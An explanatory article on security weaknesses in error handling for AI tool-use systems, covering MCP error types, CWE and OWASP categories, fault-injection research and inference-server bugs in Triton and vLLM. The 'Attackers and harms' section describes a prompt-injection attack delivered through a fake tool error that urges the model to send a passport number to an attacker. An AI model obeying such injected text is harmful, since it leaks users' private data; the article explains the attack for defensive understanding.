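# Security of Error Handling in AI Systems and Tool-Use Interfaces

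## How a tool call fails and who reads the error

Error handling is the part of a program that runs when an operation cannot finish normally, for instance because a file is missing or a value is in the wrong format. This code and the messages it produces are called the error path. Error paths have long mattered to security because a message can leak information from a system, and because what the code does after a failure may be less safe than what the programmer planned for the normal case.

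When a language model's call to outside software fails, the model often receives the error message as part of its input, and what it writes next depends on that message. A message that a programmer wrote for a log file can therefore change what the AI system does.

### Tools and the Model Context Protocol

A language model by itself only produces text, so developers connect it to outside software when they want it to look up a fare or book a seat. The model requests an action by writing a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives values for its parameters. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the application's code or Anthropic's own servers then carry out the operation, and the result returns to the conversation. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop in five steps. In its version, the application runs the tool and then sends the model a second request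 containing the tool definitions, the user's original prompt, the tool call and the tool's output. If the output is an error message, the model reads it in the same input as the user's own words.

The model needs a tool schema to write a valid call. The schema is a machine-readable description of the tool's name, parameters and their types. For example, a schema for booking flights might declare one parameter, `departureDate`, as a string of digits and slashes. Schemas are usually written in JSON Schema, a vocabulary for describing JSON data. JSON is a text format of named fields and values that most web services use to exchange data.

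The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications discover and call tools that servers offer. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*), and the current version of the specification dates from 28 July 2026. The release announcement reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the protocol's main software development kits (SDKs), the libraries programmers use to build MCP software (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads include automated installations, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many people use the protocol, but how these libraries handle errors clearly affects a lot of software.

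Every MCP call involves a host, a client and a server. The host is the AI application that a person uses, such as a chat program or a coding assistant. It creates clients, each of which talks to exactly one server. The server is the program that offers tools, either on the same machine or over the internet. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers; the host keeps the history and enforces the boundaries. A trust boundary therefore separates the host from each server, meaning that data passes there between parties that should not fully trust each other. Error messages cross this boundary just as useful answers do. Model Context Protocol does not specify how applications use their models or manage the context they supply, so the host decides which error texts the model reads.

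The client and server exchange messages in JSON-RPC 2.0, a convention for calling procedures in another program. Each request includes an ID and a method name. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires each response to include either a result or an error, along with the request's ID unless the request is so garbled that the server can't read the ID. An error contains an integer code, a message and, optionally, further data of any type.

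### One booking, stage by stage

*Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025) describes a tool called `book_flight` that takes a departure date in dd/mm/yyyy format and rejects past dates. Suppose that in August 2025 a user asks for a flight on 12 December without giving a year, and the model writes a call with the date 12/12/2024. The format is right but the year is wrong, which is one way a model can write a call that fails.

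The client now has to parse the call, turning a string of characters into named values. Parsing fails if the string is not valid JSON, for example because a closing bracket is missing. This was common enough that OpenAI's programmers warned in their Node.js library that the model may write invalid JSON or invent parameters that are not in the schema, so the application should check the arguments before using them. A forum post, *Don't trust the output for functions*, drew attention to this warning. OpenAI now applies JSON constraints to function-call arguments automatically on compatible models. These constraints address syntax errors, but the date in the example is syntactically valid.

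Next the server validates the arguments. Its published schema can require a date to have two digits, a slash, two digits, a slash and four digits, as 12/12/2024 does. But as fredericbarthelet pointed out, JSON Schema cannot require a date to be in the future. The server's own code has to compare the date with the clock, and the booking fails that check. A client that had checked the call against the schema would not have caught the error.

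With a valid date, the tool would run but could still fail, for example if the airline's reservation system did not respond in time. The tool's code would then raise an exception, a signal that an operation has failed, which other code may catch and handle.

Code must turn the rejected date or the exception into an error, and this step can also go wrong. A programmer may catch the problem but return "the date has passed" as an ordinary result. *Handling errors*, in the Model Context Protocol's Python SDK documentation, warns against this because, without the error flag, the model and every client interface treat the call as a success and the message as its answer.

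The last stage is delivery. If the connection breaks while the server is sending its response, the response is lost. Earlier versions of MCP let clients resume a broken stream, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records the removal of this feature, and the client must now send the request again under a new ID. The client cannot tell from a broken stream whether the airline has already issued a ticket. A timeout leaves the same doubt. The specification assigns timeouts no error code because they arise inside the client's own software. Model Context Protocol asks implementers only to make such local errors distinguishable from errors sent by the other side.

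The host must then translate the MCP response into the format the model's provider expects and pass it to the model. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* specifies a tool result that contains the error text and has `is_error` set to true.

### Protocol errors and tool execution errors

MCP has two shapes for reporting a failed tool call. A protocol error concerns the request itself, and the client software normally handles it. If the model had misspelled the name of the booking tool, the server's response would look like this:

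```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "error": {
    "code": -32602,
    "message": "Unknown tool: book_flihgt"
  }
}
```

A tool execution error is a result with the field `isError` set to true and a text that explains the failure. The past date produces one:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "isError": true,
    "content": [
      { "type": "text",
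        "text": "12/12/2024 has passed. Today is 08/08/2025." }
    ]
  }
}
```

The response to the past date is a success in JSON-RPC terms because it has a `result` and no `error`, so monitoring software that counts only JSON-RPC errors would miss the failure.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, a chapter of the July 2026 specification, gives the rules for choosing between the two error shapes. Unknown tools, malformed requests and server errors are protocol errors. Failures of an outside service, invalid input values and violations of business rules are tool execution errors. A request is malformed here only if its envelope, the part that names the tool and holds its arguments, breaks the schema common to all tool calls. Arguments that break a particular tool's schema count as invalid input. The Python SDK follows this reading. If the model sends a number where a tool requires a title,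 the SDK rejects the call before the tool runs and reports a tool execution error.

This line dates from November 2025. The June 2025 version of the specification listed "invalid arguments" under protocol errors and "invalid input data" under tool execution errors, so a server developer could justify either response to a call with a date in the past. In August 2025, fredericbarthelet proposed treating both as tool execution errors, so that models could read why a call was rejected and correct themselves. The November version puts both in that category (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

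Under the Model Context Protocol specification, clients SHOULD give tool execution errors to the model and MAY give it protocol errors, which the specification treats as less likely to lead to a successful recovery. The draft on the protocol's main site has the same wording. In technical standards, SHOULD marks a recommendation that implementers may depart from for a good reason, and MAY marks a free choice. One host can therefore show its model every protocol error and another can show none, and both comply with the standard.

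The TypeScript SDK's documentation is stricter than the specification. Model Context Protocol's *Errors* defines a protocol error as a response that the model never sees, and the Python documentation likewise describes the host handling the error without showing it to the model. Many hosts may well behave that way, but the host decides, and a server's author can't enforce it. The specification doesn't guarantee it either, so an author who puts a sensitive detail in a protocol error can't rely on the model never seeing it.

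Both SDKs also report a tool execution error when a tool crashes unexpectedly, although the specification classes "server errors" as protocol errors. The TypeScript SDK converts nearly every exception that a tool's code raises into a tool execution error, including one that the programmer explicitly marked as a protocol error. In Python, the programmer can raise `MCPError`, which passes through as a protocol error. The same mistake may therefore reach the model from one server but stop at the client from another. The roadmap of Model Context Protocol (2026) lists more uniform error handling among the subjects that the maintainers want to look at, but it does not commit them to including it in the next release, which is not due until 30 March 2027.

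### The readers of an error

The error text from a single failure can reach the remote caller, a log, an operator and a model's input. Text that is useful in one of these places is often useless or dangerous in another.

The remote caller is the program that sent the request. For an MCP server, this is the client. For an inference server, which loads a trained model and runs it on request, it is the application that requests the model's output. The caller needs a stable code that its software can act on and enough detail to fix the request. MCP's codes meet these needs reasonably well. The code -32700 means that the message was not valid JSON, and -32021 means that the request needs a capability the client did not declare, with the missing capabilities listed in the data field. The caller can use this information without knowing anything about the server's files, libraries or databases.

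A log needs much more: the full exception, the chain of function calls that led to it and some way to match the entry to a request. MCP reserves metadata fields for this matching in the format of OpenTelemetry, a common standard for following one request through several systems. The operator, who keeps the server running, reads the log selectively, mainly to learn whether something is broken. The Python SDK logs an error that the programmer foresaw, such as a book title missing from the catalogue, as one line at the "info" level, and a crash as a full record at the "error" level. An operator who sets the log to show warnings and above therefore sees the crashes but not the model's wrong guesses.

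The model needs a text explanation of what caused the failure and a hint about how to fix it. According to the Model Context Protocol's TypeScript documentation, the error text is all the model has to work with. In the sample code there, a tool that cannot find a note returns the identifiers of all existing notes. A stack trace from the server would rarely help, because the model cannot change the server's code.

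Problems arise when all these readers get the same error message. If a tool written with the TypeScript SDK raises an exception, the model reads the exception's message, even if it was written for someone else. The Python SDK passes on only the messages that a programmer raised deliberately for the model or the client. For any other exception, the model is told only that the tool failed, and the details go to the log. Model Context Protocol explains that a stray database message may describe the server's internals. A failed query can therefore expose its message to the model in a TypeScript tool but not in an otherwise identical Python one. Python's default seems safer, but it gives the model no help with failures that the programmer did not anticipate.

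### Attackers and harms

An attacker can be the client, the server or a third party. Anyone who can send requests to a server can act as a remote client, deliberately send malformed requests and compare the responses, as often as the server permits. The distinction between errors that the model should see and errors that it may see offers no protection, because a hostile client receives both in full. The client's name offers none either, because MCP clients and servers report their own names and versions and the protocol does not verify them. Model Context Protocol advises implementers against using them for security decisions. The specification does require servers to validate all tool inputs and limit the rate of calls.

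A malicious tool server attacks in the opposite direction. Its owner writes the entire error text and sets the `isError` flag, and a client that follows the recommendation will pass the text to the model. Under the specification, clients MUST treat a tool's annotations, the optional notes on its behaviour, as untrusted unless the server is trusted. For tool results, including errors, the specification says only that clients SHOULD validate them before passing them to the model, and its chapter on tools does not explain how to validate free text, such as a message about a failed booking. In the TypeScript SDK, a result with the error flag also skips the check against the tool's output schema that an ordinary result may have to pass.

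The attacker may also be an outsider who controls neither client nor server but whose text ends up in a legitimate error message. The sample tool that lists existing notes would be vulnerable to this if the notebook were shared and people chose their own note identifiers, because anyone who named a note would be writing part of a message that the server later sends to somebody else's model. An airline's booking service that quotes a free-text field in its error messages would create the same vulnerability, and the MCP server's only fault would be forwarding what it received.

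Five kinds of harm can follow. The simplest is disclosure, where an error message contains something its reader should not have, such as a file path, a database query or another customer's record number.

An attacker can infer a secret from differences between error messages, even if no message states it. If a booking server replied "no such booking" to some reference numbers and "not your booking" to others, a remote client could find out which numbers exist by trying them. Security researchers call a system an oracle if its responses let an attacker learn a secret piece by piece in this way.

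Unsafe parsing happens when code meets input it does not recognise and carries on with a guess. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), for example, a tool schema may refer to another schema stored elsewhere. If the software cannot fetch that second schema, it could ignore the missing part and accept any arguments, so a failed download would disable a check. MCP recommends rejecting a schema that fails to validate for this reason.

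Manipulation of the model is a harm that older software did not have. In prompt injection, a language model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user. An attacker can deliver such text in a fake error, for instance one stating that the booking will fail until the model sends the traveller's passport number to a given address. In this false-error attack, the supposed remedy is the harmful action. Genuine tool execution errors also include instructions for what to do next, as the specification encourages, so the model cannot easily distinguish the two by the form of the message.

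Unsafe continuation means that a system does something unsafe after an error. A client that repeats a booking after a lost response may buy two tickets, and a program that proceeds when a security check crashes has in effect skipped the check. Such failures can happen without an attacker. In *Raising tool call errors so agents can be self healing*, a post on the forum of LangChain, which makes software for building AI agents, one developer reported a single run in which an agent repeated a failing tool call 249 times before someone stopped it. According to the developer, the application had recorded why the model's output stopped, but the error message sent to the model omitted the reason.

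## Error handling in the software and machine learning security literature

### Why error paths are weak

Programmers write most of their code and tests for the case in which everything works. An error path runs only when memory runs out, a disk fills up or another program behaves unexpectedly, which may never happen during development. According to *CWE-754*, an entry in a public catalogue of software mistakes maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, programmers often assume that such a condition will never occur or doesn't need attention. An attacker can then cause it deliberately, as often as the system allows.

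One example in MITRE's entry is a program that requests memory from the operating system and uses the returned address without checking whether the request succeeded. Programmers traditionally defend this by saying that a program without memory will crash anyway. MITRE objects that the program might have been able to free memory elsewhere and continue. Crashing also leaves no record of whether one request was too large or memory had been leaking over time. And if the program crashes during an operation that should happen completely or not at all, it can leave the system in an inconsistent state.

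The last objection applies especially to tools that act on the world. Suppose the flight-booking server charges a card, reserves a seat and then issues a ticket. An error handler may start after any of these steps and has to work out what to undo, whereas code for the normal case always starts from the same point. GCVE's *CWE 391*, a copy of a related catalogue entry, recommends handling every exception so that the programmer can always be sure of the system's state. This standard is demanding because each further step that can fail adds another state to consider.

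In another of MITRE's examples, the program does not crash. It goes through a list of users and reads each user's private file into the same 1,024-byte block of memory. The programmer assumes that every file is exactly 1,024 bytes long and ignores the count of bytes read. When a file is shorter, the end of the block still contains the previous user's data, and the program treats it as the current user's. An attacker who can create a short file could obtain another user's data, and a test that checks only for crashes would not detect the flaw.

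*Failure to Handle Errors Correctly*, a chapter in the textbook *24 Deadly Sins of Software Security*, says that a mishandled error can leave a program in an insecure state but more often crashes it. A crash on a server is a denial of service, because every other user loses access too.

### CWE entries and the OWASP category

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is MITRE's numbered catalogue of kinds of mistakes. It is separate from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a numbered list of individual flaws in particular products. Five CWE entries cover much of what can go wrong on an error path. The right-hand column gives examples from the booking server.

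| Entry | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-209 | Generation of Error Message Containing Sensitive Information | A rejected booking returns the text of the database query. |
| CWE-390 | Detection of Error Condition Without Action | The code notices that the payment failed and issues the ticket anyway. |
| CWE-391 | Unchecked Error Condition | The code swallows whatever exception the payment service raises. |
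| CWE-754 | Improper Check for Unusual or Exceptional Conditions | The code never tests whether the airline's reply contains a fare. |
| CWE-755 | Improper Handling of Exceptional Conditions | The code notices the missing fare and books at a price of zero. |

The boundaries between CWE categories are not sharp, so two analysts could reasonably file the same empty exception handler under different CWE numbers. CVE Find's *CWE-391 Detail* says that a programmer who ignores an exception is assuming either that the call can never fail or that it doesn't matter if it does. The first assumption is wrong if an attacker can make the call fail. The second depends on what the rest of the program does with the missing result, which the programmer who wrote the call may not know.

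CWE-754 also advises that error messages contain only the minimal details useful to their intended audience and not reveal how the program detected the error. Messages should be consistent so that an attacker cannot use the program as an oracle. Padding oracle attacks, for example, recover encrypted text this way.

In 2025, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, gave error handling its own category in the Top Ten, the best-known list of web security risks, which it publishes every few years. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) lists the new category as A10, "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions". According to the summary in Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025), it applies when an application fails to prevent an unusual situation, fails to identify it, or responds badly or not at all.

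The category contains 24 CWE entries, which MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists:

- Four concern messages and debugging output that may reveal too much (209, 215, 550 and 756).
- Four concern errors or return values that the code ignores or misreads (252, 390, 391 and 394).
- Two concern missing or surplus parameters (234 and 235), and two concern insufficient privileges (274 and 280).
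- Four concern exceptions that nobody catches, that the code declares too broadly or after which it cleans up badly (248, 396, 397 and 460).
- Four are ordinary programming slips, namely division by zero, use of a null pointer, a missing default case and a forgotten `break` (369, 476, 478 and 484).
- One is failing open (636), in which a system allows an operation because its security check did not work.
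- Three are general headings (703, 754 and 755).

The 24 entries overlap. CWE-754 is a subtype of CWE-703, and four others on the list (252, 391, 394 and 476) are subtypes of 754. MITRE took the selection directly from OWASP, but it objects to including very general entries and plans to work with OWASP on a better mapping. It also prohibits labeling real vulnerabilities with the category, because a category only groups weaknesses.

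*Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions*, an unofficial guide to the OWASP Top Ten, reports 769,581 occurrences for A10 and an average exploit score of 7.11, which it describes as among the highest. OWASP's introduction to the list gives neither figure, but it explains that such scores are calculated by grouping published CVEs by CWE entry and averaging the exploitability part of their severity scores. The average for A10 therefore combines null-pointer crashes with systems that fail open. It also measures only how easy an attack is, which OWASP treats separately from how much damage it does.

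The number of times a weakness occurs has little effect on OWASP's ranking. OWASP asked its contributors, who supplied data on more than 2.8 million applications, how many applications contained a weakness at least once, so an application with 4,000 ignored exceptions counts the same as an application with one. Eight of the ten categories come from these data and two from a survey of practitioners. OWASP mentions the survey in connection with supply chain failures and logging failures, so A10 seems to be one of the eight.

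OWASP warns that the data largely reflect what the industry can test automatically, and error handling is hard to test that way. ZAP, a free scanner that tests web applications from the outside, lists five alerts under A10 on its *Alert Tag* page: buffer overflows, format string errors, integer overflows, small XML documents that expand to an enormous size, and circular type definitions in the query language GraphQL. None of these alerts would reveal that a program swallows exceptions. Two contributors of data, Sonar and Semgrep, make tools that analyze source code. Such tools can easily find an empty handler, but they have more trouble determining whether a handler with code in it does the right thing.

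### Measuring and finding faulty error handling

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) studied the damage that bad error handlers do in distributed systems, which spread data or computation over many machines. It examined a random sample of 198 user-reported failures in Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis, and classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost service. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had explicitly signalled an error that need not have been fatal, and the code that received the signal handled it wrongly.

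In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the error handler contained an elementary mistake. It ignored the error, caught far too many types of exception and shut the system down, or contained little more than a programmer's note to finish it later. In another 23%, the mistake was specific to the system, but any test that ran the handler once would have exposed it. Simple testing could therefore have caught the mistakes behind 58% of the failures. The remaining mistakes involved more complicated logic.

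Yuan and colleagues then wrote a checker, Aspirator, that searches code for three kinds of error handler: those that are empty or only write to the log, those that catch too many kinds of exception and abort, and those with comments such as "TODO" or "FIXME". They ran it on nine distributed systems, whose developers confirmed or fixed 143 of the bugs and bad practices it found. Using the checker and fixing the problems it reported would have prevented more than 30% of the catastrophic failures in the sample.

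The 92% is a share of catastrophic failures, so it doesn't measure how many error handlers are wrong in general. The failures were also accidental, but they matter for security because a small initial error led to the loss of the whole system. An attacker who can cause the small error can therefore cause that loss.

Aspirator relies on languages that mark error handlers in their syntax. In C, the language of much cryptographic software, a function usually signals failure through its return value, and nothing forces the caller to check it. *Automatically Detecting Error Handling Bugs Using Error Specifications* (Jana, Kang et al., 2016) presents EPEx, a tool for this situation. A user first specifies which of a function's return values mean failure, for example zero or any negative number. EPEx then explores the paths a calling program could take after such a value, using symbolic execution,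 which treats inputs as unknowns and follows each branch of the code. It checks whether the caller handles the failure in one of the few usual ways, such as returning an error of its own or stopping the program, and reports any path that does not as a suspected bug.

The bug-finding tool EPEx was tested on 867,000 lines of code from four libraries for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and five applications that use such libraries. It reported 130 bugs, of which 102 were real. At least 53 of the real bugs broke the security guarantees of TLS. A program that ignores a failed check of a server's certificate may exchange data with an impostor over a working encrypted connection. The program does not crash, so a tester who looks only for crashes would miss the bug.

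### How fault injection reaches error handlers

Fuzzing is the usual automated way to look for crashes. A fuzzer runs a program many times with altered inputs and keeps the inputs that reach new code. This works for errors that an input can cause, such as a failure to parse a malformed date, but it works badly for errors that come from the program's environment, because altering the input can't make the server run out of memory at a chosen line.

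Fault injection solves this by changing the program so that a call that would have succeeded reports an error instead, which makes the real handler run. A simple version makes every call at a given line fail, but an early failure can then stop the program before it reaches later handlers. For example, the booking server might use the same function to open a database connection at start-up and when it saves a ticket. If the connection always fails, the server exits at start-up and the handler for a half-saved ticket never runs.

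Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *Fuzzing Error Handling Code Using Context-Sensitive Software Fault Injection* with a tool called FIFUZZ. It identifies each possible failure by the line of code and the chain of function calls that led there, so it can let the connection succeed at start-up and fail when the server saves the ticket. FIFUZZ records these decisions as a sequence of zeros and ones, where a one means an injected failure. It alters the sequences as an ordinary fuzzer alters inputs, and keeps those that reach new code. It also alters the program's inputs, because some handlers run only with a particular combination of input and failure.

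FIFUZZ produced 317 alerts on nine widely used C programs. These alerts came from 50 distinct bugs, 32 of which developers confirmed. FIFUZZ found many bugs that the standard fuzzer AFL and several of its successors missed. An injected failure shows that a handler is broken, but not whether an attacker could cause that failure in a running system. For example, an attacker may find it easy to exhaust memory on a server that accepts large requests and nearly impossible on one that limits their size.

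### Invalid tensors and machine learning frameworks

Research on machine learning security began mainly with attacks on models, such as images altered so that a classifier mislabels them. Two early papers examined the software around the models. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Suciu and colleagues (2017) argued that an input which exploits a bug in the implementation gives an attacker more power than one which misleads a correct implementation. They used semi-automated fuzzing, disclosed five vulnerabilities and obtained three new CVE numbers. In *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) reported vulnerabilities in Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, which were popular frameworks at the time, and in their dependencies. They described attacks that crash or hang an application, change what it recognises or take control of it. The affected versions are long obsolete,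 and both papers are now mainly of historical interest.

Later work looked more systematically at how frameworks handle invalid input. The basic data type in these frameworks is the tensor, an array of numbers with one or more dimensions. A function may require a tensor of a certain shape or number type, and the framework's documentation often states this requirement only in ordinary prose. *DocTer* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) extracts these requirements from the documentation and generates inputs that satisfy or violate them. It found 94 bugs, 63 of them previously unknown, in 174 functions of TensorFlow, PyTorch and MXNet. A version without the extracted requirements found 59 bugs.

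Most users call a machine learning framework from Python, but fast C++ routines do the calculation. *IvySyn*, by Christou, Jin and colleagues (2023), fuzzes these routines directly, then writes a short Python program that triggers any crash it finds through the functions people normally use. This helped the developers of TensorFlow and PyTorch find and fix 61 previously unknown vulnerabilities, for which they assigned 39 CVE numbers.

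In a typical case, a C++ routine relies on a property of the tensor that nobody checked. A check would raise an exception that the Python programmer could handle, but without one the whole process crashes or reads memory it should not. Whether such a crash is a security problem depends on who supplies the tensor. People who crash their own scripts harm nobody else, and one can fairly ask whether each of these bugs deserves a CVE number. But on an inference server that accepts tensors from strangers, the same crash cuts off every other user.

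### The Triton crashes of 2025

*Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)*, from the security company Trail of Bits, describes two memory bugs in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server that can be triggered remotely. Both occur in the way Triton handles web requests, before it processes any tensors. They affect versions up to 25.06, and NVIDIA fixed them in version 25.07, released on 4 August 2025.

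When a request arrives at Triton, a library stores its contents in one or more segments of memory. Triton reserved 16 bytes for each segment on the stack, a limited area of memory where functions keep their working data. An ordinary request has one segment, but web clients may send a request in any number of small pieces, which lets the sender strongly influence the number of segments. The function Triton used to reserve stack memory cannot report that too little is left, so with enough segments the reservation ran past the end of the stack and the server crashed. A request of about 3 megabytes was enough to crash the default configuration, and most of the affected addresses required no login by default.

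The vulnerable code had no error path for this failure. NVIDIA's fix moves the reservation to the heap, a larger area of memory where a failed reservation raises an exception. New code catches the exception and sends the caller an error that includes the C++ library's description of it. That description probably reveals little here, although a different Triton error message did expose the name of an internal memory region.

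Both bugs received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and at least one had been in Triton for more than five years. Trail of Bits demonstrated only crashes. The researcher tried and failed to take control of the server through the bugs, but the company considers such a takeover realistic because the security firm Wiz had disclosed one on Triton. An automated tool had flagged the risky function call, but the researcher at first considered the problem theoretical because the number of segments is normally one, which is the assumption CWE-754 warns about.

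### Bug studies of inference engines

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, studied 929 bugs in five open-source engines that run language models (llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM). They collected closed bug reports up to 1 December 2024, drew a random sample for each engine and read the sampled reports by hand to identify the bugs.

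They attributed 37 bugs, about 4%, to incorrect exception handling. In one of these, llama.cpp crashed on an out-of-range input instead of raising an exception. Another 10 bugs, about 1%, came from incorrect request parsing, which includes failing to give feedback on malformed input. In one case, a malformed `system_prompt` setting made llama.cpp hang without a warning.

These shares are small compared with crashes, which made up 65% of all symptoms in the study, partly because Liu and colleagues classified each bug by the component or mistake that started it, such as an outdated library or a tensor of the wrong shape. In one case, TensorRT-LLM crashed because a tensor had five dimensions where the routine expected three or four. They counted that as a mismatched shape, but arguably the engine also failed to reject the tensor properly. The 4% therefore covers only bugs in exception code.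 The share in which better error handling would have limited the damage must be larger, but it can't be calculated from the published categories.

About 1% of symptoms were silent errors, in which the software failed without a visible error. In one case, llama.cpp converted a damaged model file into a new file without warning, so the fault would appear only when someone ran the model. The true share of silent errors is probably higher, because people are less likely to notice and report them than crashes.

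### Bug studies of MCP servers

Two studies published in 2026 classify faults in MCP servers but count different things. In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) selected 279 projects that use the Python SDK. They used a language model to identify bug reports, grouped the reports by topic and read the 407 that concerned MCP. They excluded 24 unclear reports and assigned 419 labels to the rest, giving some reports more than one label.

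Only three labels, or 0.7%, fall under "Error Reporting and Robustness", which covers uninformative messages and unhandled exceptions. Another 14 concern mismatches between a tool's declared parameters and the values it receives, and five concern operations that a tool logged as successful although they had no effect. Error handling therefore accounts for 0.7% of the labels if it means only the code that reports a failure, or about 5% (22 labels) if it also includes the code that should have detected it.

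The language model that selected the bug reports classified 77% of 40 test issues correctly, so it probably missed some real bugs. Such errors matter little for the large categories, but adding or removing three reports would greatly change the smallest ones.

In the same study's survey, two thirds of the developers who answered had encountered faults in tool response handling, more than for any other type, although this type accounts for only 18 of the 419 labels. Both numbers can be right, since a developer who notices an unclear error message, for example, may fix it without reporting it. Taraghi and colleagues also define the type broadly, including not only error reporting but also responses that are too long for the model and data in the wrong format.

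Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, studied faults that appear while a server is running. From 473 active projects in several programming languages, they chose the 200 with the most fault reports and confirmed 833 relevant discussions by hand. Tool faults make up 23.0% of these, and data and schema faults make up 17.6%.

| Study | Sample | Closest category | Share |
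|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 929 bugs in five inference engines | Incorrect exception handling | 37 (4.0%) |
| Taraghi and colleagues | 419 fault labels from Python MCP servers | Error reporting and robustness | 3 (0.7%) |
| Owotogbe and colleagues | 833 runtime faults in MCP servers | None; spread over several categories | Not available |

Error handling has no category of its own in this taxonomy but appears in many places. Some servers reported application failures as HTTP status codes instead of MCP errors. In FastMCP, a popular library for building servers, requesting a nonexistent prompt returned an internal server error, so a client could not tell a wrong name from a broken server. In another project, the server printed ordinary command output to the channel reserved for protocol messages, which disrupted the client's parsing. Taraghi and colleagues found the same problem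 with log messages, so logging meant to help an operator can break the connection.

Failures reported as successes are more troubling for a language model. Owotogbe and colleagues observed servers that returned well-formed success responses despite incorrect behaviour. For instance, one note-keeping server returned an empty result for certain addresses although matching notes existed. A person might suspect a fault and look in the folder, but a model that receives an empty list has little reason to doubt it and may well tell the user that there are no notes.

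The developer survey in this study supports the general findings but not every number reported. Of the 55 respondents, 73% had encountered faults in tool execution and 67% in passing on results. According to the abstract, respondents had encountered an average of 20 of the 27 fault types, but the results table gives an average of 44% per type, or about 12 of 27. The questionnaire used an earlier list of 45 items, and 44% of 45 is about 20, so the abstract may have combined the old count with the new total. About 1,200 people received an invitation, and the 4.6% who replied may have had more trouble with MCP than the rest.

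### Gaps in the evidence

All three bug studies count defects of any kind, and most of these defects are of no use to an attacker. Studies of MCP vulnerabilities classify their cases on a different basis. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the vulnerabilities in its dataset as mostly severe and concentrated in input validation failures, such as commands injected into a tool's parameters. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collects 53 vulnerabilities from 45 servers. A tool that accepts a dangerous parameter never enters its error path, so these collections are a poor guide to what happens when a tool does enter it. No study discussed here gives the share of vulnerabilities in AI software, as opposed to bugs, that arise from error handling.

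Public bug reports are also a weak source for security problems. Owotogbe and colleagues found few security faults in their sample, but the developers they surveyed rated these faults as serious. Companies may discover such faults in private audits and never discuss them publicly. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) similarly criticises earlier research for analysing MCP's architecture or building malicious servers for experiments without systematically assessing the code of public servers. The field has nonetheless grown quickly. *From REST to MCP* (2025) reviews work on threats, maintainability, faults, the size of the ecosystem and the quality of tool descriptions, including an assessment of 1,899 servers.

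The software has changed since researchers collected the data. The sample of inference engine bugs ends in December 2024. Owotogbe and colleagues gathered their projects in September 2025, two months before the MCP specification was clarified so that invalid arguments should be reported as tool execution errors. Some of the inconsistencies they found may have come from the old wording, and only a newer sample could show whether such inconsistencies have become rarer.

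Fault injection is the most obvious method still to try. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest injecting schema mismatches, malformed tool results and false success responses to see whether servers, SDKs and monitoring tools detect them, but they leave the work to others. A test modelled on FIFUZZ could make an airline's service fail after each step of a booking and compare the server's report with what actually happened. The test would also have to include the host, because clients and host applications control which error text reaches the model, and both MCP fault studies leave them out.

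## Error messages that reveal a server's internals

### How a developer's message reaches a remote caller

Most error messages that leak internal details were good messages for their intended readers. A library's programmer writes them for other programmers, who will have the source code open, and includes whatever would help find the fault, such as a file path, the name of a memory region or a description of the object that caused the trouble. The library raises an exception with this text attached, and the exception passes up the call stack until a function catches it.

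In a web service, that function often answers the remote caller. It has to send something back, and in Python the quickest way to get text is `str(e)`, which turns the exception `e` into its message. The programmer who writes this line usually doesn't know what the text will be, because it may come from the service's own code, an image library or one of that library's dependencies, and an upgrade to any of them can change it. A reviewer sees nothing sensitive in the line, and a test that triggers one kind of failure shows only one of the many possible messages.

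Leaks of this kind, which MITRE catalogues as CWE-209, often do little harm by themselves. An attacker who learns a file path, for example, can't do much with it unless the server has another weakness. But attackers combine flaws, and an error message can supply the one piece of information an attack lacks. Researchers have published two such attacks on inference servers. The error message revealed a name in NVIDIA's Triton and a memory address in vLLM.

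### The name of Triton's private memory

Triton runs models from many frameworks and has a separate component, called a backend, for each. The Python backend runs models written in Python. Several other backends depend on it, so models configured for those may still use it for part of their work. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a chain of flaws that starts in the Python backend and could let an attacker without a login take over the server.

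The Python backend consists of two programs. A C++ program handles the inference requests, and the other, called the stub, loads the model and runs it. They exchange data through shared memory, a region that both can open, because this is faster than copying large tensors back and forth. On Linux, such a region appears as a file in `/dev/shm`, and a program with the right permissions can open it by name. The backend gives its region a long name that ends in a unique identifier.

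Wiz found that a very large request could make the backend run out of room in this region. The backend tried to enlarge the region, failed and raised an exception, and Triton returned the text to the caller. Besides reporting the failure, the text gave the region's full name:

```
triton_python_backend_shm_region_4f50c226-b3d0-46e8-ac59-d4690b28b859
```

This message is useful to an operator, who can look up the region in `/dev/shm`, check its size and give the server more shared memory. The caller only needed to know that the request was too large.

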